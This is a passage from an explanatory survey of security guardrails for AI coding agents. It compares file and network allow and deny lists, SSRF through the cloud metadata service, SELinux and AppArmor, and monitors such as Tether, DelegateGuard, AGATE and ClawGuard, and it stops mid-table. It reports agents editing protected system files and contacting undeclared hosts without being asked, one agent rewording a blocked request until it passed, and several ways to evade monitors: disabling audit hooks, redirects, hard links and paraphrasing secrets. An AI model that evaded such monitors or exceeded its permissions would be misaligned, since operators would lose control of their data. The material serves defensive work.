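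The tracer may have weaknesses even within one process. The paper describes it as an audit hook, and its test is a Python file, so it probably relies on Python's built-in audit hooks. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced these hooks, says they make a program's actions visible to administrators but are not a sandbox. Python's *gh-87604*, a later change to the documentation, warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from inside Python. The hook also receives the path just before the file opens, which would leave a small gap between resolving the name and using it.

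How serious this is depends on the threat. An agent that opens a secrets file by accident while fixing a bug won't disable a hook to do so, and the tracer seems much better than a path check at guarding against such accidents. An agent under prompt injection may run code that an attacker wrote to evade the monitor. A check in the same process as that code fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, so the operating system should enforce the restrictions instead.

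Enforcement there still has to cover every route to the data. Garfinkel found that monitors tend to check obvious requests, such as opening a file, and overlook indirect ones. A monitored program can get data without opening the file itself if another process passes it a file that is already open, or if a background service looks the data up for it.

### A secret that is not on the list

Even a tracer that covered every process and left no gap before the file opened would not protect the web shop's relocated credentials or its delivery key. It would report both paths correctly but allow the reads, because neither path is on the list.

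The rename in the experiment differs from the web shop's relocation. Writing a temporary file and renaming it puts new content under a protected name, so a monitor that follows the rename will eventually encounter that name. In the web shop, the credentials were moved out of the protected name, and nothing moves them back.

Checking by effect doesn't remove this difficulty, because the monitor can classify a read as secret access only if the file is already marked as secret. In the experiment, the secret files were already marked. The ceiling is an allow list of effects, but it allows reading ordinary files, and any file not marked as secret counts as ordinary. For reads, the gate therefore works like a deny list of files.

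Most research on enforcement starts from an existing policy. Rashidi notes that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the review addresses mistakes in the policy.

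## Lists of permitted and forbidden network endpoints

A secret that an agent reads does less damage if the agent can't send it anywhere, so many guardrails also restrict network connections. Suppose the web shop's team moves its agent to a rented cloud machine, where it needs access to the delivery company's service, a software package registry, a documentation site and the public repository where the shop publishes some of its code. An allow list would need only four entries, which makes it far more practical here than it was for the project's files. However, a network endpoint is harder to specify precisely than a file.

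### One service, several names

When an agent fetches a URL, the software looks up the host name's IP address in the domain name system (DNS), a shared directory, and connects to that address. The server may reply with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different URL, which starts the process again. A guardrail can check the host name, the address or both, either at the beginning or at every step, and the result can depend on what it checks and when.

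A file's inode shows when two names lead to the same file, but network services have no equivalent. Only a service's operator knows every name that leads to it, and they can add or move names without telling anyone.

The owner of a host name decides which address DNS returns for it, so an attacker who owns a name can make it resolve to a harmless address when the guardrail checks it and to an internal one when the agent connects. This is another case of the gap between check and use. *CWE 918*, a reference page for developers, recommends checking the addresses that a name resolves to as well as the name. This is reliable only if the agent then connects to the address the guardrail checked.

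Redirects can get past a domain check even when no DNS record changes. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a check on the first domain may approve a request that ends at a different one. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, part of a reference site for web developers, advises against following redirects automatically and recommends checking each new URL against the allow list.

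A proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other programs, also hides the destination. The operating system opens a connection to the proxy, whichever site the proxy then contacts. If the web shop sends all its traffic through a proxy, a list of IP addresses in the kernel can't distinguish the delivery company from any other site, so the proxy has to do the checking.

### The address that hands out credentials

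Lists of forbidden endpoints typically include the address 169.254.169.254, where cloud companies run a metadata service that gives software on a rented machine information about that machine. According to *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the service also supplies temporary credentials for any role (a set of permissions) that the customer has attached to the machine. AWS introduced the service so that developers would not have to store permanent keys on the machine. The temporary credentials reduce the need for files like `config/secrets.env`, but a list of sensitive files doesn't cover them because software gets them from a network address.

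Only software on the machine can reach the address. This blocks outsiders but not the web shop's agent, which runs on the machine.

The address also shows that names and resources on a network don't match one to one. Every AWS machine uses the same address to reach its own credentials. One service can also have several names. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* lists three for its version of the service: the host name `metadata.google.internal`, the same IPv4 address that AWS uses, and an IPv6 address. A deny list that contains only the IPv4 address misses the other two. Google Cloud tells customers to sandbox any process that should not have access to the service.

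Attackers knew about the metadata service long before anyone deployed coding agents. In server-side request forgery, someone outside a network gets a server inside it to send a request that the outsider couldn't send. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a chapter of a University of Wisconsin textbook, gives the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One as an example. The attacker used a misconfigured firewall to get credentials from the metadata service, then took personal and financial information about more than 100 million people. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position as the bank's server, because an outsider influences the address of a request sent from inside the network.

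AWS responded by changing the service, adding protections that don't depend on knowing all of its names. In version 2, a program has to start a session to get a secret token, then include that token in every request. Most misconfigured firewalls don't pass on the type of request that starts a session. The service also refuses to issue tokens for requests with the header that proxies usually add, and by default the token can't leave the machine.

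These measures protect the credentials against requests relayed from outside. They do much less against an agent that can run programs on the machine, because AWS designed the service to let any software there get its own token. The web shop's team would have to turn the service off, block the agent's process from reaching it, or give the machine a role with very few permissions.

AWS also counts the calls that still use version 1 and advises customers to require version 2 once the count reaches zero. This uses access records to tighten a rule, though a person still makes the change.

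### Why OWASP prefers allow lists

The security non-profit OWASP, in *A10:2021* (2021), tells developers not to rely on deny lists or text patterns to prevent request forgery, because attackers have ready-made collections of ways to bypass them. It recommends instead an allow list that specifies the protocol, port and destination. OWASP also recommends disabling redirects and having firewalls block all but essential internal traffic.

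If a service has several names, a deny list must contain all of them, because omitting even one leaves the service exposed. An allow list needs only the name the agent uses for each permitted service, and it blocks every other name, including those nobody on the team knows about.

OWASP wrote this advice for ordinary web applications and repeated it in its 2024 guidance, which recommends checking outgoing requests against an allow list. CPO Magazine reports that OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks merged request forgery into "Broken Access Control", the top category.

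An allow list also needs maintenance. OWASP suggests giving each firewall rule an owner and a lifecycle tied to the application that needs it. Otherwise the web shop might still permit the delivery company's host name years after the contract ended, when somebody else could own that name.

A list of permitted sites works less well for an agent that browses the web to answer questions, since it may need almost any site. OpenAI argues that a rigid list of trusted sites would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them. Some systems try to avoid this by having a language model write a list for each task, while OpenAI changed what the guardrail looks up.

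### When a permitted site receives the secret

Websites receive the whole URL of each request and commonly log it. If an attacker gets an agent to put private data in a URL, the site's operator can read the data in the log, and the user may never notice. OpenAI's guardrail therefore checks the exact URL against public URLs recorded by an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has already recorded the URL, the agent may fetch it automatically. OpenAI reasons that a URL that was already public is much less likely to contain this user's data. If the crawler has not recorded the URL, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request.

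The set of pages the agent may fetch changes as the crawler finds new ones, so the scheme is adaptive, although it doesn't learn from the agent's own requests. OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and, according to its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, also uses it for navigation in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. It seems well suited to reading public pages. It would work poorly for the web shop's delivery service, because no crawler would have seen a URL containing a new order number, so somebody would have to approve each request.

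Torassa (2026), in *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env*, describes a similar gap in his own firewall, which blocks any agent action its policy doesn't permit. A request to a documentation site on the allow list could still carry a secret out. He concludes that an allow list can't protect the data itself because it authorises programs, destinations and directories only by name.

The new version of his firewall reads the secret files on a list and searches every outgoing request for the values in them, including several encoded forms. This helps when a secret reaches the agent by an unexpected route, such as a program's error message. But somebody has to list the files, so in the web shop the firewall would not recognise the relocated credentials or the delivery key.

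### Five guardrails against 26 attacks

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a list of destinations works, and what the alternatives add, when one agent delegates part of a task to another. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send certain clauses to an outside address.

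DelegateGuard gives the worker a grant that records its holder and purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A worker can pass on part of its authority but cannot add to it. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it lapses. The monitor permits an action only if the requester holds the grant, the purpose, operation, labels and destination are all within the grant, and no grant in the chain has lapsed. The outside address isn't among the worker's permitted destinations, so the monitor blocks the request to it but still lets the summary go to the user.

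The comparison used five simulated office tasks, each with one legitimate destination: handling email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating a customer record. Tran-Truong and colleagues constructed 26 attacks. Some require authority that the worker lacks, such as access to an outside address. Others stay within the worker's authority, for example by using a permitted destination or misdescribing the data. An attack counts as a leak if the secret reaches a place the attacker can see.

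| Guardrail | What it examines | Leaks (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Static allow list | The destination | 3 | 0 |
| Label-based flow control | The data's label and the destination | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | The content | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | The grant and the chain of delegation | 3 | 0 |

Only 18 of the attacks leaked anything without a guardrail. The static allow list reduced that to three, as did the two more elaborate schemes that don't read the content.

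All three remaining leaks come from the code-review task. The agent in that task has information about an embargoed security flaw, and its only legitimate destination is a comment on a public code repository. A compromised worker can post the details of the flaw in that comment. Neither the allow list nor DelegateGuard blocks the post, because the destination is on the list and the worker is allowed to write there.

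The output monitor stops these leaks because it looks for the secret itself. But it also blocks four of the five legitimate actions, because those tasks require the agent to give confidential material to the user or put it in an internal record, and the monitor doesn't check whether the recipient is entitled to it. The secrets were also easy to detect because each contained a known marker. A monitor that had to recognise an embargoed flaw described in different words would probably miss some leaks.

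### Why the three leaks remain

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that these leaks come from the monitor's choice of inputs, not from a fault in their program. The monitor's decision is a function *d*(*h*, *p*, *o*, *L*, *s*, *c*), where *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *o* the operation, *L* the set of labels, *s* the destination and *c* the chain of grants. If the monitor permits a harmless comment on the public repository, it also permits one where the secret replaces the text and all six inputs stay the same. Anyone who can see the repository can then read the secret. The length of the text isn't an input either, so a longer secret gets through too.

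The proof is sound, but it depends on the secret and the harmless comment having the same labels. That can happen because the grant lets the worker post material labeled as embargoed, or because the label is wrong. Both apply in this test, since the code-review grant covers embargoed material and the worker declares its own labels, although the design calls for the systems that supply the data to assign them. A monitor could stop this leak without reading the text if the labels were reliable and the grant allowed only public material in comments, but it would then rely on another component to have judged the content correctly.

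A limit on the volume of outgoing data would help against bulk theft, such as an agent copying out a whole customer database, but it would do little to protect the web shop's delivery key, which fits easily into an ordinary comment.

The paper recommends combining authorisation with a check on content sent to destinations that outsiders can see, but leaves building the combination to future work. Its results suggest that this could work. All four false blocks involved material going to the user or an internal record, so an output monitor that examined only the public comments would have stopped the three leaks without blocking any of the five legitimate actions. Outside the test, its success would depend on how well it recognised secrets that carry no marker.

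### What the scores depend on

The leak rates largely reflect the choice of tasks. In a larger test of complete workflows, the allow list, label-based flow control and DelegateGuard each had a leak rate of 0.20, and one task in five had a public destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues replayed the attacks on three more tasks with public destinations, and DelegateGuard let 36 of 84 through. It let none through when they treated every legitimate destination as internal. A company could estimate its exposure by counting how many permitted destinations the public can read.

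In ten further cases, DelegateGuard blocked an action that the static allow list permitted because the destination was still on the list. In five, the user had cancelled the task but the worker tried to finish it. In the other five, the worker tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

Both schemes depend on whoever decides the permissions. DelegateGuard takes its initial grant from a trusted component that translates the user's task into permissions. In another test, none of the 45 attacks succeeded when the grant was minimal. Adding one outside address for convenience let 30 of them through, even though the monitor worked as before. Most of the other mistakes tested had no effect or blocked legitimate work. The extra address caused no false blocks that might have alerted someone.

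The researchers designed these attacks themselves, a practice that Rashidi criticised across the field. They state which tests only confirm that the program follows its own rules. In one of these, the monitor processed 517,401 real emails without an error, but it never reads the text, so it repeated the same two decisions each time.

### What a permitted service can reach

A permitted endpoint can also give the agent access to everything that endpoint can reach. In July 2026, an internal service that OpenAI let its agents use for software packages became their main route to the public internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

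People who write an allow list usually consider what data could leave through each entry. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), from the software company GitLab, argues that they should also consider what each service can contact, because an agent that takes over a service gains its connections. For example, the web shop's list includes a package registry. If the registry's server can reach the whole internet, an agent that takes it over may be no more restricted than it would be without a list.

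GitLab recommends restricting the service's outgoing connections to the few sources it needs and blocking administrative functions that ordinary clients never use. It also recommends giving any internal service that untrusted software can reach the same protection as one exposed to the internet. These measures are also static lists, applied one step further from the agent.

GitLab also recommends monitoring the traffic. A package service usually handles short connections and small downloads, and most requests succeed. A long connection, a large upload or a series of requests for packages that don't exist should therefore raise an alert, even when the destination is permitted.

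## Labels instead of names in SELinux and Tether

The guardrails described so far need someone to list the sensitive paths or addresses, and they stop protecting a secret once it is under a name nobody listed. The alternative is to attach a sensitivity label to the file or its data. In the 2000s, Linux developers argued for years over whether access rules should refer to names or labels, and most of their arguments also apply to coding agents.

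### The AppArmor dispute

AppArmor and SELinux are Linux kernel security modules that can restrict a program more tightly than the user who runs it. AppArmor uses a profile for each program that lists the paths it may use, and blocks everything else. An administrator writes the profile or has AppArmor draft it from a recorded run. SELinux stores a label with each file's inode, and its rules state which programs may use files with which labels, so access doesn't depend on the name a program uses to reach a file.

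When AppArmor's developers proposed adding it to the standard kernel, some of the strongest objections came from people who worked on SELinux. *The AppArmor debate begins*, a 2006 article on the Linux news site LWN, explains their main complaint. `/etc/shadow` is only a name for the file in which Linux keeps its users' protected passwords. If an attacker can create a second name for the same file, a rule about the first name may not apply.

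Johansen (2007), an AppArmor developer, gave the fullest defence of path rules in *AppArmor FAQ*. He argued that programs find files by name and depend on finding the right contents there. For example, the login program expects `/etc/passwd` to contain a valid list of accounts, and a label on the original file doesn't help if someone puts a different file in its place. Crispin Cowan, another AppArmor developer, acknowledged in a message quoted in *Re* (2008) that SELinux deals with this by restricting who can change the parent directory. Johansen also argued that a path rule can cover files that don't exist yet, and that administrators can change it without relabelling the disk.

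Morris (2007), an SELinux developer, argued for labels in *Re*, a reply to Johansen on the kernel mailing list. He wrote that a path is only a way to locate an object and is not a reliable guide to its security properties. He pointed out that kernel programmers lock an object itself, not the path to it. He also rejected the idea that path rules were closer to Unix tradition, because Unix has always kept a file's owner and permissions in the inode, which makes them a simple kind of label.

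Johansen conceded that labels are a good way to ensure secrecy, because the label stays with the data as it moves through the system. Path rules, he wrote, put more emphasis on integrity. Morris disagreed about integrity, which SELinux was also designed to protect, but he did not dispute that labels work well for secrecy. This matters a great deal for guardrails in cases like the web shop, where the problem is mostly secrecy.

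The computer scientist David Wagner, in *Re* (2007), thought that both methods had strengths and weaknesses and that users should choose between them. He was more concerned that AppArmor did not yet control network connections or communication between processes, which an intruder might use to get out of the sandbox. His concern falls under Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access, which a system can fail to meet whether it uses names or labels.

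*TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* (Corbet, 2008) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, eventually ruled path-based modules acceptable. AppArmor joined the standard kernel in 2010, so an administrator today can use either system.

### The web shop's secrets under both systems

Suppose the web shop's team tries each system on its agent. The AppArmor profile lets the agent read the whole project except `config/secrets.env`. For SELinux, the team labels that file "secret" and all the other files "project", and allows the agent to read only files labelled "project".

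The symbolic link that exposed the passwords earlier doesn't get past AppArmor or SELinux. AppArmor works out the path after the kernel has followed the link and found the file. A hard link can get past AppArmor, because AppArmor compares only the path used to reach the file. Under SELinux, both paths lead to the same inode and therefore to the same label.

A reader of the LWN article defended AppArmor, arguing that it blocks every unlisted path by default, so giving a file a new name doesn't help an attacker unless the profile permits that name. Another reader replied that some programs need very permissive profiles. A text editor has to open files all over the system, and an attacker could put a link at any permitted path. A coding agent is similar because it needs access to most of the project.

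The clearest advantage of labels over path rules is that they survive a rename. If the team renames `config/secrets.env` to `config/shop-keys.txt`, AppArmor stops protecting the file because, as Johansen states, it considers only a file's current name. SELinux still blocks the agent, because a rename changes the directory entry but not the inode or its label.

However, the web shop's team moved the credentials into `config/app-settings.yaml` instead of renaming the original file. If they used an ordinary text editor, `config/app-settings.yaml` would keep its "project" label, and the agent could read the credentials. SELinux attaches labels to files, so its protection doesn't follow text that someone pastes into another file.

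Copying causes a similar problem, because a copy is a new file with its own inode. *Re*, a 2007 message by Smalley, an SELinux developer at the US National Security Agency, explains that a new file's label depends on the process that creates it and the label of the parent directory. A backup of `config/secrets.env` might therefore get the label of the backup folder. *AppArmor for Fedora*, a mailing-list discussion from the same year, says the program should set the right label or at least preserve the original's. SELinux can reduce the risk by limiting which programs may read "secret" files and where those programs may write. AppArmor protects the copy only if a rule covers its path.

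Path rules do better than labels when a program saves a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one, as many programs do. *Re*, a message from April 2006, points out that the standard tool for editing the password file works this way, so any protection that relied only on the inode would break at the first edit. SELinux policy handles this by letting only approved tools change the password file and giving the files they create the most restrictive label. If the web shop's policy doesn't cover the developers' editor, saving `config/secrets.env` could silently change its label from "secret" to "project". AppArmor's rule would still apply, because the name is the same.

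The same trade-off applies to new files. An AppArmor pattern can block every future `.env` file in the project, whereas SELinux, as Smalley described it, ignored the file name, which he proposed taking into account. Another remedy, described in the Fedora discussion, is for SELinux to give the new file its most restrictive label until a separate program relabels it. But file names aren't always informative, and Brindle (2007), in *Re*, gives the example of temporary files with random characters in their names. A path rule can't distinguish an administrator's file from an ordinary user's, but SELinux can, because different processes created them.

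Neither system protects the delivery key in `docs/shipping-notes.txt`. The name looks harmless, the folder contains documentation, and an ordinary editor created the file.

### How Tether follows data between files

A label would protect the relocated credentials only if it followed the file's contents and not just its inode. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and two American universities, describes a monitor for coding agents that attempts this.

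Tether runs each shell command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so the command doesn't change the real files directly. A tracer records the system calls (requests to the kernel to open, read or write something) that the command and its child processes make. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it. Tether translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits every action in the record, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

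Unlike the tracing monitor that Qin and colleagues tested, Tether follows child processes, and a blocked command leaves the files as they were.

System calls show that a process read one file and wrote to another, but not whether the written data came from the first file. Tether assumes that it did. It treats the write as a copy if the process has read one file, and as a combination if the process has read several. If a process prints anything to the screen, Tether assumes that the agent has now read every file the process read. These assumptions cause some false alarms, but Tether would miss real leaks if it assumed the opposite.

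Between commands, Tether remembers a state *S* = ⟨*T*, *P*, *σ*⟩. *T* is the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far in the run. *P* records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges. *σ* gives the label of each file and network address. The labels for secrecy run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a separate pair marks data as Trusted or Untrusted. Writing *a* ⊔ *b* for the stricter combination of two labels, the main rules are:

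| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file *r* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*r*) |
| The agent writes to file *r* | *σ*(*r*) becomes *σ*(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| A command copies file *r* to file *d* | *σ*(*d*) becomes *σ*(*r*), combined with the label of *d*'s folder; *T* stays the same |

The last rule leaves the agent's context alone because a program can copy a file without showing the model what is in it.

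In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a harmless status report to GitHub but must not send out the company's inventory, which is labelled Sensitive. Tether allows the agent to upload the report at first. When the agent copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it because the report's label is now Sensitive. Each copy passes on the label, so Tether would still block the upload however many temporary files the data passed through.

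A monitor that keeps a log of past events, but no labels, has to reconstruct the chain of copies every time. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with one such tool, Dogwood from AWS, which needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* steps takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and four steps require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block files unrelated to the inventory.

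Tether is closer to a path-based system than SELinux is, because it keeps its labels in a table indexed by path, in standard form, while SELinux stores them with the inode. A label survives a rename because Tether records the rename as a copy followed by a deletion. If the web shop's agent had moved the credentials into `config/app-settings.yaml` with a shell command, the Secret label would have moved with them. In the example, the team moved them by hand outside Tether, so Tether had no record of the move and could not update the table.

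### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that, for every policy in the language, adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged.

They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy in their experiments. The guarantees hold for any starting labels and for runs of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if the context contains none when the run starts. Another is that data labelled Secret never reaches an outside host. The researchers used a language model to write proofs, but Lean checks every step, so this is not a reason to distrust the proofs.

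The proofs apply to sequences of Tether's 11 actions, but they don't show that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. A mistake in the translation could give a file too low a label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random sequences of file operations, carrying out each sequence with a variety of programs and system calls, and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones.

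The researchers also told an agent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. The attack success rate was 40 per cent against the first version and fell to zero by the third, as the researchers repaired faults. One early fault was that the tracer missed hard links, the same kind of alias that AppArmor's path rules miss. A second copy of the model discarded any action outside the range that Tether is claimed to cover, so the zero success rate applies only within that range.

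### Results on recorded runs

The main evaluation uses recorded runs from two sets of tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, with 88 main tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena covers software engineering, with more than 340 main tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. The agent worked only on the main task in the benign runs and also pursued a side task in the attack runs.

Sistla and colleagues replayed these runs in Tether and counted how many it blocked. They kept only runs that they could reproduce and in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which left 1,590 benign runs and 344 attack runs. Recall is the share of attack runs that a monitor blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of benign runs it blocks. The false-allow rate is 100 per cent minus recall.

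Tether blocked all 344 attacks. It also blocked 74 of the benign runs, a false positive rate of 4.7 per cent. The rate was 2.3 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 per cent on LinuxArena.

These are good results for a monitor that doesn't use a language model to make its decisions, but it would probably do worse in practice. The attack runs come from at most 85 different side tasks, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Because the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't respond to a block by trying something else. The reported false positive rate may also be too low, because the researchers repeatedly tested their policy on benchmark runs and improved its rules until it no longer blocked too much. A team writing a policy for its own project would start with one that had been refined much less.

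The selection of runs matters even more. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs can't be assessed without understanding their content. For example, an agent might maliciously change source code that it has permission to edit, and no label would reveal it. Many other runs involve databases or background processes, which Tether can detect but can't yet follow. A stricter policy can block these or refer them to the user, but this would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. The web shop's agent, for instance, could hardly fix bugs in the order system without using the database.

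### The 74 false alarms

The 74 benign runs that Tether blocked fall into three groups. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected system file, such as `/etc/passwd`, without being asked to, often while installing a package or testing permissions. In seven, the agent contacted an outside host that the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider the block correct in these two groups and suggest that Tether could in future ask the user instead. This is reasonable, but blocking these edits can make package installations fail, and developers may object to that.

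In the remaining 17 runs, the agent did nothing it shouldn't have. It searched a whole directory tree for some text with a tool such as `grep`, which opens and reads every file, including the secret ones, even if it prints only a line from the documentation. Tether detects the reads but can't determine which file the printed line came from, so it treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks what follows. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls.

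Those 17 runs are only about 1 per cent of the 1,590, but coding agents search constantly. In the web shop, an agent that searched the project for the delivery company's name would also open `config/secrets.env`. Claude Code's deny rules have the opposite weakness and may let such a search through. The team could avoid many of Tether's false alarms by telling the search tool to skip the labelled files, but would have to keep the exclusions up to date.

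Even a low false positive rate can be a burden when attacks are rare, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether's rates would produce about 46 false alarms for every correct one, enough to tempt users to turn off the monitor.

### Comparison with auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a second language model to judge each action. Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source implementation of auto mode on the same recorded runs, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tested it once with its default rules and once with instructions that contained Tether's policy, including the task-specific lists and labels.

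| Monitor | Attack runs blocked (of 344) | Recall | Benign runs blocked (of 1,590) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 100% | 74 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 | 91.6% | 155 | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given the rules and labels | 307 | 89.2% | 55 | 3.5% |

With the default rules, most of auto mode's false positives were file edits that the task had explicitly allowed. Giving the model the policy reduced these errors but let more attacks through, because the model did not consistently block requests to hosts outside the permitted list. A static allow list checks hosts correctly every time. Neither version detected attacks hidden in scripts. The model could also give different verdicts on the same run.

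The results differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Of the 37 attacks that auto mode missed when it had the policy, 35 were in MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, it blocked 143 of 145 attacks and only 23 benign runs, while Tether blocked 69 benign runs. The choice between auto mode and Tether is therefore less clear for software engineering tasks like the web shop's than the overall recall suggests.

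The comparison also favours Tether because it includes only runs that Tether can trace completely. Auto mode's main potential advantage is on the other runs, where a monitor has to judge whether a code change is malicious, but Sistla and colleagues did not test the two on those runs. They suggest combining a tracer with a trusted model that classifies the actions the tracer can't interpret. The guarantees would then depend on the model classifying those actions correctly.

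### Who assigns the labels

Tether's labels follow data well once assigned, but at the start of a run they come from rules that match patterns in file names and addresses. The default rules, for example, label any path that contains `.aws/credentials` as Secret. A file that matches no pattern gets a default label, which in the experiments was Public and Trusted.

The starting labels are therefore a static list, with the usual gaps. In the web shop, a rule for `config/secrets.env` would label that file Secret, but the credentials that the team moved by hand to `config/app-settings.yaml` and the delivery key in `docs/shipping-notes.txt` would be Public. Tether would then let the agent send either to any host the task permits, and would label every copy Public. The seven guarantees would still hold, because the researchers proved them for any starting labels, including wrong ones. DelegateGuard's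 authorisation rules also depended on correct labels.

The team could make unlisted files Secret by default, which would turn the list into an allow list. But the agent couldn't read a file until someone had classified it, and a busy project gains new files every day.

SELinux's history suggests that good labels take a lot of work. Morris advised installing a system with its labels from the start to avoid relabeling a machine already in service. Sistla and colleagues say that the security community took about five years to develop practical SELinux policies. Many administrators can share one policy because operating systems have a fairly standard layout. Software projects differ much more, so each team would have to label its own files. In the experiments, the researchers used each task's description to decide which paths and hosts were sensitive or permitted.

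### When the model rewrites the data

A label can also be lost when data passes through the language model. Badhe and Tiwari found this in *Agent Skill Security* (July 2026), a study of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools for agents. Their monitor tagged sensitive text and checked for the tags before each tool call. It reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 23 per cent, but it tracked sensitive information correctly through the intermediate steps only 66.67 per cent of the time.

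Badhe and Tiwari attribute the failures to paraphrase. The tags were attached to exact strings of text, so when the model summarised or reworded the sensitive material, the tag disappeared but the information remained in the output. They conclude that tracking information through a language model is still an open problem.

Exact matching protects the web shop's credentials better than these figures indicate, because a paraphrased password is useless to a thief. An agent could still avoid a match by encoding the password. A confidential contract or an unpublished security flaw, however, is just as damaging when reworded.

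*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor that records where an agent's data came from. AGATE stores short fragments of the files and web pages the agent reads, along with their source. When the agent tries to send or write something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for those fragments in the outgoing data and applies the policy for their source. In one test, a forged note claimed that the user had approved permanently deleting emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt, but the agent reworded its request and a later call went through. The test did not involve a real mailbox.

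AGATE also blocked legitimate work. It issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of these denials to ordinary reuse of text, such as copying part of one file into another, and two to files that happened to share a name. They did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. Matching exact text can therefore miss attackers who change the wording and block legitimate work, which often has good reason to repeat text.

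Tether avoids the paraphrase problem by relying on labels instead of wording. Its benchmark policy keeps Secret data out of the agent's context, so the model can't paraphrase it. When the agent reads a Sensitive file, the label of its whole context rises to Sensitive, and anything it writes afterwards gets that label too, however the model rewords the contents. As a result, Tether can't distinguish a summary of the file from an unrelated remark. The policy has no action for lowering the label, so after reading one Sensitive file, the agent can't send anything to an outside host for the rest of the run, even a question to a public documentation site.

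## Lists written by a language model in ClawGuard and a self-evolving defence

Like a deny list, SELinux and Tether need somebody to decide which files are sensitive, and that can depend on the task. An agent repairing the web shop's checkout page doesn't need the database settings, but one repairing the login script might. Researchers have tried having a language model either write a new list for each task from the user's request or add rules to a permanent list after the agent does something harmful.

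### One policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early design of the first kind. When the user sets a task, a language model writes a policy for that task alone. For each operation available to the agent, such as deleting a file or sending an email, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it and which text patterns its arguments must match, and gives a reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then compares each proposed action with the policy. If the code denies an action, it passes the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

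In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It bans deleting emails because the task doesn't require it.

The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tool documentation, and whatever else the developer decides to trust. In the prototype, this included the names of all files and folders. The model never receives emails or the contents of files, since an attacker could hide instructions there. In the web shop, it would therefore receive the filename `config/app-settings.yaml` but not the password in that file.

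Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office and file-management tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used invented tasks, but it shows how a policy can permit an action for one request and deny it for another.

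Criticism of Conseca has focused on the model that writes the policy. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Conseca assumes that this model is safe, and a compromised agent could still plan its way around the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees that a generated policy grants only the access the task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy can be no better than the model's understanding of the task and of what the user wants.

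### How ClawGuard combines two lists

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence on the model by adding a fixed list that the model can't override. Before the agent uses any tool, ClawGuard prompts the agent's own language model to turn the user's request into a structured set of rules. The prompt instructs the model to leave out any permission the task doesn't need, and to make the agent ask the user when the need is unclear. The user can edit the rules before they take effect.

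| Subject | Rules the model writes for the task | Examples from the fixed base list |
|---|---|---|
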